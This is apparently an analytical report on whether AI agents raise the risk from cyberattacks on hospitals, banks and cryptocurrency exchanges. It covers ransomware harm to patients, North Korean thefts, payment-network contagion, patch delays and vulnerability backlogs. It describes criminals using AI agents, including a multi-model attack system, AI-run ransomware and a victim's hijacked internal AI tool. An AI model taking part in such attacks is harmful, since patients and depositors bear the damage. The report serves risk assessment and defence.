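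Change Healthcare, part of the American company UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024, an attacker working with the BlackCat gang got in with stolen login details, and the company disconnected its systems. Although the attacker did not need to touch any hospital's own computers, 74 per cent of the nearly 1,000 hospitals that answered a survey reported a direct effect on patients, such as delays in authorising treatment. The main pharmacy and payment services came back within about a month, but others took until November. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and put its costs from the attack that year at about $3.1 billion. The American Hospital Association's news service reports that the hackers took the records of 190 million people (AHA, 2025).

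Synnovis does laboratory work for hospitals in south-east London. In June 2024, ransomware from the Qilin gang disabled most of its systems, and the two main hospital trusts it serves postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures. Services took several months to recover, and the attack cost Synnovis about £33 million. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death.

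An attacker can target a hospital without a staff like Conti's, which had dozens of people on its payroll. BlackCat and Qilin rented their software to outsiders, known as affiliates, for a share of the ransom. Affiliates usually keep 70 to 80 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). This arrangement meant that one or two people could attack a hospital with professional tools before AI agents existed. An agent that wrote the ransomware would save them the gang's share, which would make the crime more profitable but would not make a new kind of attack possible.

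### Do these attacks kill patients?

The best evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces*, by the American health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. It links their database of ransomware attacks to the bills of every patient in traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The data run from 2016 to 2021 and include 74 attacks on 163 hospitals. The final version appeared in an economics journal (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026).

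Simply comparing deaths before and after an attack would be misleading, because a hospital under attack turns ambulances away and so treats different patients. The study looks instead at people who were already in a hospital bed on the day the hospital discovered the attack. They tend to be sicker than patients who went home in the previous five weeks, since longer stays go with worse illness. To remove that difference, the economists measured the same gap at similar hospitals in the same state, but outside the attacked hospital's own region, and subtracted it:

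effect = (*D*_in − *D*_before at attacked hospitals) − (*D*_in − *D*_before at comparison hospitals)

*D*_in is the death rate among patients who were in hospital when the attack began, and *D*_before is the rate among patients whose stay ended in the five weeks before the attack. The economists also adjusted for age, illness and type of treatment.

Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raises the death rate among Medicare patients in hospital when it starts by 1.27 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.1). The average death rate is 3.74 per cent, so this is a rise of 34 per cent, or about one extra death for every 79 of these patients. When they compared the attacked hospitals with ones attacked at least five weeks later, the estimate was 1.40 points, or 38 per cent.

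The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Excluding the two largest attacks lowers the main estimate only to 1.15 points, but the interval then just includes zero. An earlier draft by McGlave and colleagues reported an increase of 0.77 points, which was not quite statistically significant (*P* = 0.07). It also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, possibly because some patients who died in hospital would otherwise have died soon after going home.

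Paubox, a company that sells secure email to healthcare providers, reports that another early version of the study estimated 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or 0.6 to 0.9 for each of the 74 attacks. The true figure could be higher because the study leaves out younger patients and anyone with a private Medicare plan.

Newer research shows more about who gets hurt than about how many. Straw and colleagues collected 316 examples of harm from 59 studies from 13 countries and from health forums on Reddit. The patients most at risk were those with time-critical conditions, such as stroke or cardiac arrest, and those whose treatment depends heavily on computers, such as people with cancer. More than half of the examples came from Reddit and are hard to check, and a list of examples can't show how common each harm is.

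*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that English hospitals affected by the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 scored about 7 points worse on an index of deaths for that year. WannaCry disrupted hospitals for only days, so it is unlikely to have caused such a large difference over a whole year. The hospitals it hit may have had other problems, including old computers.

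An attack also affects nearby hospitals, because they take in the patients the attacked hospital turns away. However, Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in the nearby hospitals.

### Why hospitals are weak targets

Hospitals can keep using a scanner after its software stops receiving updates. TechTarget's *Cyberthreat actors shift from ransomware to patient extortion* summarises a report in which the security company Trellix lists old technology and the growing variety of connected medical devices among the sector's main weaknesses. McGlave and colleagues note that most American hospitals also have profit margins in the low single digits, so they have to weigh hiring a security specialist against hiring a nurse.

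Hospitals also cope badly without their computers. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* reports a Black Book Research survey of 284 people who buy security products for European hospitals. Of these, 59 per cent were confident that their hospital could run safely for 24 hours without electronic records, but only 14 per cent were confident about 72 hours. A quarter had rehearsed a full shutdown in the past year. Ireland's health service needed months to recover.

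A break-in at a shared supplier can disrupt many hospitals at once, as happened with Change Healthcare and Synnovis. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes attacks on a radiotherapy company that affected more than 40 health systems. At one of them, Yale New Haven Health, over 200 cancer patients could not be treated for more than a week. The faulty update that CrowdStrike sent out on July 19, 2024 was an accident, but it gives an idea of how far such a failure could spread. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected simultaneous network disruptions in 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could measure.

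### How cheaper attempts raise the harm

A simple formula shows why attackers don't have to become more skilled to do more damage:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals spend $2 million a year attacking hospitals. If each attempt costs $5,000, they can make 400 attempts. If agents cut the cost to $500, they can make 4,000 for the same money. The table uses 0.75 deaths per successful attack, about the middle of the range from the Medicare estimate. The other numbers are invented.

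| | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 400 | 5% | 20 | 15 |
| Cheaper attempts, same chance | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 150 |
| Cheaper attempts, half the chance | 4,000 | 2.5% | 100 | 75 |
| Cheaper attempts, a tenth of the chance | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 15 |

Even if agents are only half as good as the people they replace, deaths would rise fivefold. Hospitals would have to cut an attack's chance of success to a tenth to keep deaths from rising.

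More break-ins also make it more likely that one of them hits a shared supplier. If one in a thousand successful attacks does, the chance of at least one such disaster in a year is 2 per cent with 20 successful attacks and about 10 per cent with 100.

The FBI's co-deputy director, Andrew Bailey, says in EIN Presswire's *FBI Co-deputy Director Andrew Bailey discusses current cyber and physical threats* that criminals now automate the early steps of an intrusion, which lets them "multitask". CrowdStrike found that the budget for tokens is the main limit on agent-run campaigns, which suggests that cheaper models would lead to more attempts.

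But the table probably overstates the increase. A gang needs people to negotiate with its victims, and the South Korean suspects had to recruit callers to press for payment. The extra victims that are easy to attack may also be small clinics, where a shutdown endangers fewer people than at a large hospital.

### Attacks on healthcare in 2026

The research firm Comparitech found that ransomware attacks on healthcare in the third quarter of 2026 were 40 per cent higher than in the second and more than double the figure for a year earlier, according to National Law Review's *Ransomware Attacks Against the Health Care Industry Doubled Over the Past Year*. Attacks averaged 3.33 a day, or about 306 in the quarter, 185 of them in the United States. These figures cover drug makers and billing companies as well as hospitals.

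National Law Review can't be right to call these attacks "confirmed". *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Comparitech recorded 2,627 claimed attacks across all industries in the quarter and that only 247 had been confirmed. Most of the healthcare attacks must therefore be claims by the gangs, who have a reason to exaggerate.

Sources also differ on the FBI's figures for 2025. AHA (2026) reports 460 ransomware attacks on healthcare and 182 data breaches, whereas TechTarget's *FBI IC3* gives 278 ransomware attacks and the same 182 breaches. Since 278 and 182 add up to 460, AHA may have mistaken the total for the number of ransomware attacks. AHA gave 238 ransomware attacks for 2024, so the increase was 17 per cent using the lower figure and 93 per cent using the higher.

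Some of the 2026 attacks closed facilities for weeks. In August, ten sites run by AnMed, an American health system, were still shut after 15 days, according to coverage cited in Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. Fox News' *Hospital cyberattacks threaten patient safety* reports that a ransomware attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center closed clinics across the state, though emergency care continued. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) relays a count based on news reports and public announcements, so the count will have missed some incidents.

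AI is only one possible reason for the rise. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Nord Security, which sells security software, found a 50 per cent increase across all industries over the same 12 months and attributes much of it to gangs recovering from police action. Nord Security also found that gangs increasingly steal data without encrypting files, because theft is quicker. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* cites a finding that nearly 75 per cent of ransomware attacks on hospitals between 2016 and 2021 affected patient care. If gangs keep moving towards theft alone, the share of attacks that affect patient care should fall even as the number of attacks grows.

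No one has publicly tied a hospital shutdown to AI agents. The intruder who used agents against at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations took medical records, but Infobae mentions no interruption to care. According to Coker, researchers believe that JadePuffer, the extortion campaign whose operator kept no decryption keys, was the first ransomware attack run entirely by AI. Coker does not identify the victim.

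Surveys suggest that AI plays some part in most attacks. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reports that 84 per cent of ransomware victims polled by the security firm Semperis said their attackers had used AI. The figure gives little idea of how many attacks agents carried out, because victims usually can't see how an attacker worked, and using a chatbot to write a convincing email would count.

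### Do criminals avoid hospitals?

There may be fewer attacks than the formula implies, partly because criminals may fear what the police will do if a patient dies. Some have acted as if they do. In 2020, attackers who had apparently mistaken a Düsseldorf hospital for a university handed over the decryption key when police told them what they had hit. In December 2022, the LockBit gang apologised for an attack on a children's hospital in Toronto and released a free key. Conti's free key for Ireland fits the same pattern.

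But these concessions came after the damage had begun, and the number of attacks on healthcare kept rising. An FBI official told The Record of the gangs, "I can't think of anything that's off limits to them." McGlave and colleagues cite leaked documents showing that another large gang, Trickbot, deliberately targeted healthcare during the pandemic. The AHA's cybersecurity adviser, John Riggi, says gangs choose hospitals because the danger to patients increases the pressure to pay.

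Police pressure can backfire. In December 2023, the FBI seized BlackCat's websites, and the gang's administrator responded by encouraging affiliates to attack hospitals. The attack on Change Healthcare came two months later. Still, police action seems to reduce ransomware overall for a time, since Nord Security credits it with helping to reduce attacks in 2025. It probably deters a small group within reach of the police, like the suspects in Seoul, more than it deters the Russian-speaking gangs behind most attacks on American hospitals.

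Agents could weaken what restraint attackers show toward hospitals. Someone who sends agents against thousands of addresses may not know that one belongs to a hospital until its systems have stopped. A frightened attacker can then help only by handing over a working decryption key, which JadePuffer's operator did not have.

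## Could a small group use AI to disrupt the financial system?

A small group could probably steal hundreds of millions of dollars from a poorly protected cryptocurrency business, and individuals have already done so without AI. Stopping payments across a country is much harder, and no cyberattack is known to have caused a financial crisis.

Stealing from a financial institution is different from disrupting the financial system. An institution that is robbed either absorbs the loss or fails, but disruption spreads to people the attacker never targeted. For example, if one bank can't send payments, other banks can run short of money, or depositors can hear that a bank is in trouble and withdraw their savings. The largest theft on record caused little disruption, and an attack that stopped payments might earn the attacker nothing.

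### Three thefts blamed on North Korea

In February 2016, hackers inside the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders in its name to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to instruct one another. The orders would have moved $951 million out of Bangladesh's account at the New York Fed, which held back 30 of them. The other five, worth $101 million, went through, but $20 million sent to Sri Lanka was returned after a bank on the route queried a misspelt name. The remaining $81 million went to the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos. The US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer over the theft in 2018.

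The Bybit theft of February 2025 was far larger. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation that the bureau calls TraderTraitor. According to Fortune (2026), the attackers started with the laptop of a software developer at an outside company whose platform Bybit used. Bybit's chief executive then approved what looked like a routine transaction.

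Sabin (2026) reports in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* that about $6.3 billion left Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in roughly 20 minutes on October 29, 2026. Stablecoin issuers and other partners froze about $2.85 billion of it.

The Bangladesh Bank thieves kept about 9 per cent of what they tried to take, while the Binance thieves still had about 55 per cent after the early freezes. This difference is a large part of why thieves prefer cryptocurrency exchanges to central banks.

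### What part did AI play at Binance?

Binance published its first full account of the attack on November 3. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes a campaign that began in June, when an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had learned who his colleagues were. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded a second employee to open a malicious test assignment. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) adds that this employee had met the head of the fictitious company online.

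On October 20, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' machines. Nine days later they reached the system that signs withdrawals.

The AI tool therefore belonged to the victim. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes a Binance statement that lists "compromised internal AI tooling" beside fake interviews and malicious downloads. The tool may have saved the attackers a few days' work or opened a route they would not otherwise have found, and the published sequence of events is consistent with either. The episode resembles the hijacking of an honest owner's agent more than an attack by the thieves' own agents.

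It is less clear whether the thieves also used their own AI. On October 30, analysts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign of it, but Binance had not yet published its findings. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive employees.

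Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Cyber Heist* that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, saw thousands of transactions in a short period and concluded that the thieves had automated the laundering. An ordinary script can do that without a language model.

### Who blames North Korea, and who denies it?

The FBI named TraderTraitor again on October 31. Chainalysis and another tracing company, TRM Labs, had reached the same conclusion within a day of the theft, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026).

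Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, dismissed the accusation as "absurd rhetoric". President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea," but said investigators might still conclude that it was, according to Associated Press' *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack and Criticizes FBI Probe* (2026).

On November 23, the US Department of Justice announced a move to forfeit over $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency that it said North Korean actors had stolen from Binance (*United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). It put the total frozen, seized or returned by then at over $2.9 billion.

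### Has a small group ever stolen on this scale?

North Korea can assign far more people to a theft than a small group can. *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* cites a US Army estimate of about 7,000 people in its cyber units, who reportedly work at least 15 hours a day, six days a week. Binance says it stopped 57 other attacks in 2026 that it suspects were North Korean. If the October theft was the only one to succeed, the success rate was about 1 in 58. A state can afford to pay people for that many failed attempts, and cheap AI agents might let a small group afford as many.

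However, thieves have taken hundreds of millions of dollars without a state's backing. In 2016, Ilya Lichtenstein broke into the exchange Bitfinex and took about 120,000 bitcoin. The bitcoin was worth about $71 million then, and several billion by the time American agents seized most of it in 2022. He and his wife later pleaded guilty to laundering the money. In 2021, a hacker who claimed to be acting alone took about $610 million from Poly Network, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, and returned nearly all of it within weeks.

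Both thefts came before modern AI agents. One or two people have already matched the Bangladesh Bank theft in the amount stolen. No hack that took more than $1 billion, valued at the time, seems to have been traced to a small independent group. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) reports a Chainalysis estimate that North Korean hackers were behind 89 per cent of reported losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026.

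Keeping stolen money may be harder than taking it. Lichtenstein moved only about a fifth of his bitcoin in more than five years. The Straits Times' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* reports that by late November, more than $600 million of the Binance money had passed through THORChain, an online exchange that doesn't check identities, and $342 million through a service that mixes several people's coins in one transaction. The article cautions that the THORChain total may count some money more than once. Even if no money was counted twice, the two sums come to only 27 per cent of the roughly $3.45 billion that nobody had frozen in the first days.

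An agent could move stolen coins between thousands of addresses, but somebody still has to turn them into ordinary money. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) studied how North Korea does this and had difficulty separating North Korean activity from that of outside facilitators because their laundering networks overlap. If those facilitators take other customers, a small group could presumably hire them, but they might steal the money or talk to the police.

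A group that succeeded could pay for many more agents. Three per cent of the unfrozen Binance money would be about $100 million, ten times the budget of an OC4 operation.

### CyberCartel's campaign against Latin American banks

Criminals have also begun to use agents against ordinary banks. On October 21, 2026, the security company Straiker published *CARLIY0S*, an investigation of the group CyberCartel. Some of the group's known operators have attacked Latin American financial institutions for more than a decade. According to the investigation, CyberCartel built a system, also called CARLIY0S, that gives different jobs to commercial models, including Claude, Grok and Kimi. Four roles based on Claude assess possible attacks and debate targets, and one of the four makes the final decision.

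On September 24, Straiker obtained a copy of the group's database of stolen credentials. The database held 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses, 903 account numbers and 43 credentials for payment infrastructure. The headline of Straiker's report refers to attacks on more than 400 banks and financial institutions.

About 65 per cent of the records are email addresses, which are worth little by themselves. The payment credentials are more alarming because some might let a thief send money rather than just collect data. But the South Korean ring stole 8.2 million records and earned about $226, so the number of stolen records is a poor guide to income.

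Straiker sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from alarm about them. But its evidence came from the attackers' own files, which makes it better than a victim's guess about whether AI was involved. The campaign supports the weaker claim that AI helps experienced criminals reach more targets, but it does not show what a newcomer could do to a bank.

### How one bank's failure to pay could spread

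Banks settle large payments by moving money between their accounts at the central bank. A bank doesn't normally set aside enough cash in the morning to cover everything it will send that day. It relies on payments from other banks to fund its own.

Suppose Bank B normally receives $10 billion a day from Bank A and pays out $10 billion to Banks A, C and D. Bank B starts the day with $6 billion. If an attack stops A from sending payments but not from receiving them, B can pay out only $6 billion of the $10 billion. Banks C and D, which were expecting some of the remaining $4 billion, may have to delay payments of their own. Bank A also can't pass on the money it has received.

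In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), New York Fed economists Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee used records of real payments between American banks to work out what would have happened if one bank had been unable to send any for a day. They counted another bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day unusually far below their normal level.

If an attack stops any one of the five most active banks from sending payments, an average of 38 per cent of the network by assets, excluding the attacked bank, becomes impaired. An impaired bank is short of cash that day but wouldn't necessarily collapse, because it may own plenty of loans and bonds that it could borrow against.

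The damage grows if banks notice the problem and withhold their own payments until they know who can pay. Eisenbach and his colleagues estimate that the payments not made could then exceed two and a half times America's daily economic output.

The most relevant result for a small group is that attacks starting at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could also impair a significant part of the system. A shared supplier could spread trouble among banks that have little to do with one another. A group might therefore not have to break into one of the five giant banks. It would have to know which smaller banks or suppliers mattered, but AI agents are fairly good at that kind of research.

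The study estimates the effects of a successful attack. It gives no probability that anyone could carry one out, and its main estimate does not include a rescue by the central bank.

### What limits the damage

Central banks have dealt with failures like this before. In November 1985, a software fault left the Bank of New York paying for government bonds it received but unable to deliver them to buyers and collect the money. The New York Fed lent it more than $22 billion overnight, and the bank fixed the fault. Such lending also works against a cyberattack, provided the central bank can tell that the bank is solvent.

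In the closest recent case, in November 2023, ransomware from the criminal gang LockBit hit the American brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The brokerage settles trades in US government bonds, one of the world's most important markets, and the attack left it temporarily owing BNY Mellon, another bank, about $9 billion. ICBC put money into the brokerage, and staff carried settlement details to the other parties to its trades on a USB stick. These measures stopped the problem from spreading, and the bond market kept working.

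Banks also keep backup sites, can delay suspicious payments and can sometimes recall money sent by mistake or fraud. Backups are less useful if an attacker has been altering the records for weeks, because the copies contain the same false entries. Finding out which balances are right could take much longer than restarting a computer. The attacker would need access to the records and would have to go undetected for a long time, and newer models have improved little at avoiding detection in tests.

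Cryptocurrency lacks most of these protections. No central bank lends to an exchange that runs short, and cryptocurrency payments are usually irreversible. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz point out that exchanges hold customers' money much as banks do but are not subject to the same regulation. Stablecoin issuers saved much of the Binance money by freezing it, but TRM Labs estimated that the thieves had quickly moved $2.4 billion to where no issuer could freeze it.

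Binance survived the theft because it could cover the loss. It stopped withdrawals for about two days and had replaced 98 per cent of the missing assets by November 3. After withdrawals resumed, customers took out a net $4.72 billion, about 3 per cent of the platform's holdings, according to IBTimes UK's *North Korea Says FBI's Binance Heist Claim Is 'Absurd Rhetoric'*. Those figures imply that Binance held about $157 billion, so the theft was about 4 per cent of its holdings.

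Crypto Valley Journal's *North Korea denies crypto theft at Binance* (2026) quotes Binance co-CEO Richard Teng saying that withdrawals "pretty much normalized" after 24 hours. Binance was offering customers fee rebates and a share of a $20 million reward pool at the time, which may have kept some of them from withdrawing. A smaller exchange that lost a large part of its assets would probably have failed, as Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, did in 2014.

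### How worried are the financial authorities?

American officials treated the newest models as a threat to banks as soon as Anthropic began its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called a meeting with Wall Street's biggest names to discuss attacks on bank systems and how to prevent them. Anthropic had said that the model could cripple parts of the internet, including major financial institutions.

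A meeting at that level shows that the officials thought the danger was urgent, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is. The warning was about what the model could do, not who might use it.

The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024, published before these models existed, put an extreme cyber loss for a single firm at about $2.5 billion, more than four times the figure for 2017. It also found that no cyber incident had yet threatened the financial system as a whole. Binance's loss was two and a half times the report's extreme case and did not threaten the system either, although a loss of the same size at a bank that handles other banks' payments might have.

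### Could a false rumour do it without a break-in?

Banks lend out most of what their customers deposit, so a sound bank can run out of cash if too many customers want their money at once. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of deposits and $2 billion in cash, and can borrow another $4 billion from the central bank against its loans. It can pay until customers have withdrawn 60 per cent of deposits. A customer who expects others to withdraw because of a rumour has a reason to withdraw first, even if he thinks the rumour is false.

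The clearest case was in Bulgaria in June 2014, when emails, texts and social media posts claimed that First Investment Bank, one of the country's largest, was in trouble. Customers withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly $550 million) in a day. Police arrested several suspects, the government arranged a credit line of 3.3 billion leva for the banking system, and the bank survived. In Britain in 2019, false WhatsApp messages led Metro Bank customers to queue at London branches to empty their accounts and safe-deposit boxes, but the bank stayed open.

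Both rumours spread when customers already had reasons to worry. Another large Bulgarian bank had collapsed the week before, and Metro Bank had recently admitted to an accounting error. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion of deposits in one day in March 2023, but it had just announced losses, and more than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the government insurance limit. Fast communication speeds up a run, but these cases suggest that a rumour can only start one if the bank has an actual weakness, or at least a plausible one.

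AI can produce many versions of convincing posts, images and voices for little money. In February 2025, the British research group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed AI-generated rumours about banks to 500 British customers. About 61 per cent said they would be at least somewhat likely to move their money. The researchers estimated that £10 of advertising could shift up to £1 million of deposits.

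That estimate is hard to believe. At the same rate, £10,000 of advertising would move £1 billion, and someone would probably have brought down a bank this way by now. People who say they would move their savings may not do it, especially if their savings are insured, and a bank can respond to a false story within hours. The survey is better evidence that people find such stories believable than that they would cause a bank run.

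Spreading a rumour is still the easiest of these routes for a small group, since it requires no access to a bank's computers and no money laundering. The group could also profit by betting against the bank's shares, though the trades would leave a record for investigators. The rumour would be most likely to work if the bank was already in difficulty, when a false report of a cyberattack might do as much harm as a real one.

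## Do defenders gain as much from AI as attackers?

A company that writes its own software and can update it overnight probably gains at least as much from AI as its attackers do. A clinic or small water utility that depends on someone else to write a fix, and then on a contractor to install it, probably gains less than its attackers. The argument's fourth premise, that operators of essential services cannot strengthen their defences fast enough, is therefore much more convincing for operators that rely on others for fixes than for those that can update their own software.

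### One search, two uses

An agent looking for flaws reads the code, guesses where it might go wrong and tests the guess. These steps are the same for a programmer who wants to repair the flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it. One side's discovery can also help the other. In 2026, an AI agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software that companies use to give support staff remote access to computers. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that one group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups did so within seven days.

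Defenders have advantages because they can search for flaws before they release a program, read all of their own code, and protect every user with one fix. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it repaired in all of 2025. Google fixed 433 flaws in a single update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in a similar update in 2025. It had found 401 of them itself, according to *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (The Business Times, 2026). Early access to new models can also give defenders a head start.

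Attackers have advantages too. They need only one way in, while a defender has to guard against all of them. They can read open-source code as easily as the people who wrote it. They can also study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, then attack computers that don't have the fix yet. The autonomous system that Google found in November chose its attacks by studying new fixes.

### The exposure window

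A computer is exposed from the moment an attacker can exploit a flaw in it until the moment it runs the fix. Before that happens, somebody has to discover the flaw, the software's maker has to repair it, and the computer's owner has to install the repair. If defenders discover the flaw on day *D*, repair takes *R* days, installation takes *I* days, and attackers have a working exploit on day *A*, then

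exposure = *D* + *R* + *I* − *A* days,

or zero if that is negative.

AI makes both *D* and *A* earlier. But *A* can't be much later than the day the fix comes out, because attackers can study the fix. If they need *x* days to turn it into an exploit, the exposure lasts at least *I* − *x* days.

Attackers took an average of 72 hours to exploit a flaw in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026, according to Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future, quoted in The Business Times. At those averages, a bank that installs fixes in two days was safe from the average attacker in 2025 but is now exposed for a day. For a clinic that takes 30 days, exposure rose only from 27 days to 29, so faster exploits make little difference. Agents affect the clinic more by making small targets cheap to attack, so more people may try during those 29 days.

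### How one repair took 71 days

The programming language PHP runs about 70 per cent of the websites whose server language is known. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server without a password. According to Infobae, the oldest faulty code dated from 2012.

AI helped most with discovery. A researcher at the security firm Calif, working with an AI tool, made his first discovery two days after he began looking, and Calif reported it on August 11. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) adds that OpenAI independently pointed to the same cause on the same day.

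The repair came out on October 21, 71 days after Calif's report. A PHP developer had noticed signs of the problem in 2024, but nobody had shown how to exploit it. The possible fixes risked breaking existing programs, and the developers could not agree on one. They made the repair their top priority after Calif's report, but researchers reported further ways to exploit the flaw on August 24 and September 18. AI tools helped check the reports, but people still had to judge them and choose a fix.

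Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had only one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and that the security team had dealt with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or irreproducible reports since July. If AI makes reports easier to write, it can slow repairs as well as speed them up.

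The flaws did not stay secret for the whole 71 days. On October 17, four days before the fix, one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Someone may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently. On the day of release, the security company Chainguard, which had received the fix early to prepare, published software containing it more than six hours too soon. The PHP Foundation complained that this let attackers study the fix before other users could get it, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

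Installation was the least complete stage. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that nearly a week after the release, 11.2 million PHP services had a fixed version and 32.5 million still had a vulnerable one, according to Censys, a company that scans the internet. Updates surged for two days and then fell sharply. Some of the 32.5 million were probably safe, because suppliers often add a fix without changing the version number. Another 60 million services did not reveal their version.

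### How many flaws are waiting for a fix?

Other open-source projects were also slow to fix flaws, as PHP was. Infobae reported that Anthropic's models had found 6,157 flaws in open-source programs, and that the company knew of only 516 fixes by October 2, or about 8 per cent.

The larger figure is probably the number of reports Anthropic had sent to the programs' maintainers, not the number of flaws its models had found. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which showed these figures on November 2:

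| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The number of reported flaws fell from 6,157 in October to 5,087 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. By November, maintainers had repaired about 12 per cent of the reported flaws.

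The backlog is growing. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs, according to the same count as quoted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project. Over the next five months or so, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws and learned of 532 more repairs. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

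The backlog may be less serious than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of those flaws may not be real, and it may not know of every repair. But a repair counts as soon as the maintainers release it, even if no one has installed it. Anthropic says that human review, which comes before repair, limits the pace, and outside firms had looked at only a sixth of what the models found.

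Outsiders have had trouble checking these numbers. In June the security company VulnCheck could see only 27 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, although Anthropic said 88 had official advisories. Anthropic keeps details out of the ledger until a disclosure period ends, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

Google counted 5,045 newly published software flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, the most quoted figures for the whole industry. The rise is partly good news, since makers often publish a flaw when they release its repair. It also overstates how much the danger has grown. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) notes that automatic numbering inflates the count, with about 5,000 entries for the core of the Linux operating system alone. Google saw attackers exploit only one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026. A small IT team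 could therefore safely postpone most updates if it knew which ones were urgent, but working that out takes time and skill.

### When does more searching favour defenders?

If attackers and defenders both search harder for software flaws, which side benefits depends on how hard they were already searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study this with contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into the attacker's chance of winning. They find that growth in investment on both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high enough. This holds in their simple models of both ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws.

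A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of each other. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, which on average number

100 × *q* × (1 − *q*).

This rises until *q* reaches one half and then falls. The defender has usually missed whatever the attacker finds when neither side searches much, but has already fixed nearly everything when both search thoroughly.

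A defender that finds a flaw is still exposed until it installs the fix on its computers. If it has installed only a share *m* of the fixes, the attacker can use 100 × *q* × (1 − *m* × *q*) flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw (*q*) | Usable flaws if every fix is installed | Usable flaws if a quarter of fixes are installed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 70 |
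| 99% | 1 | 74 |

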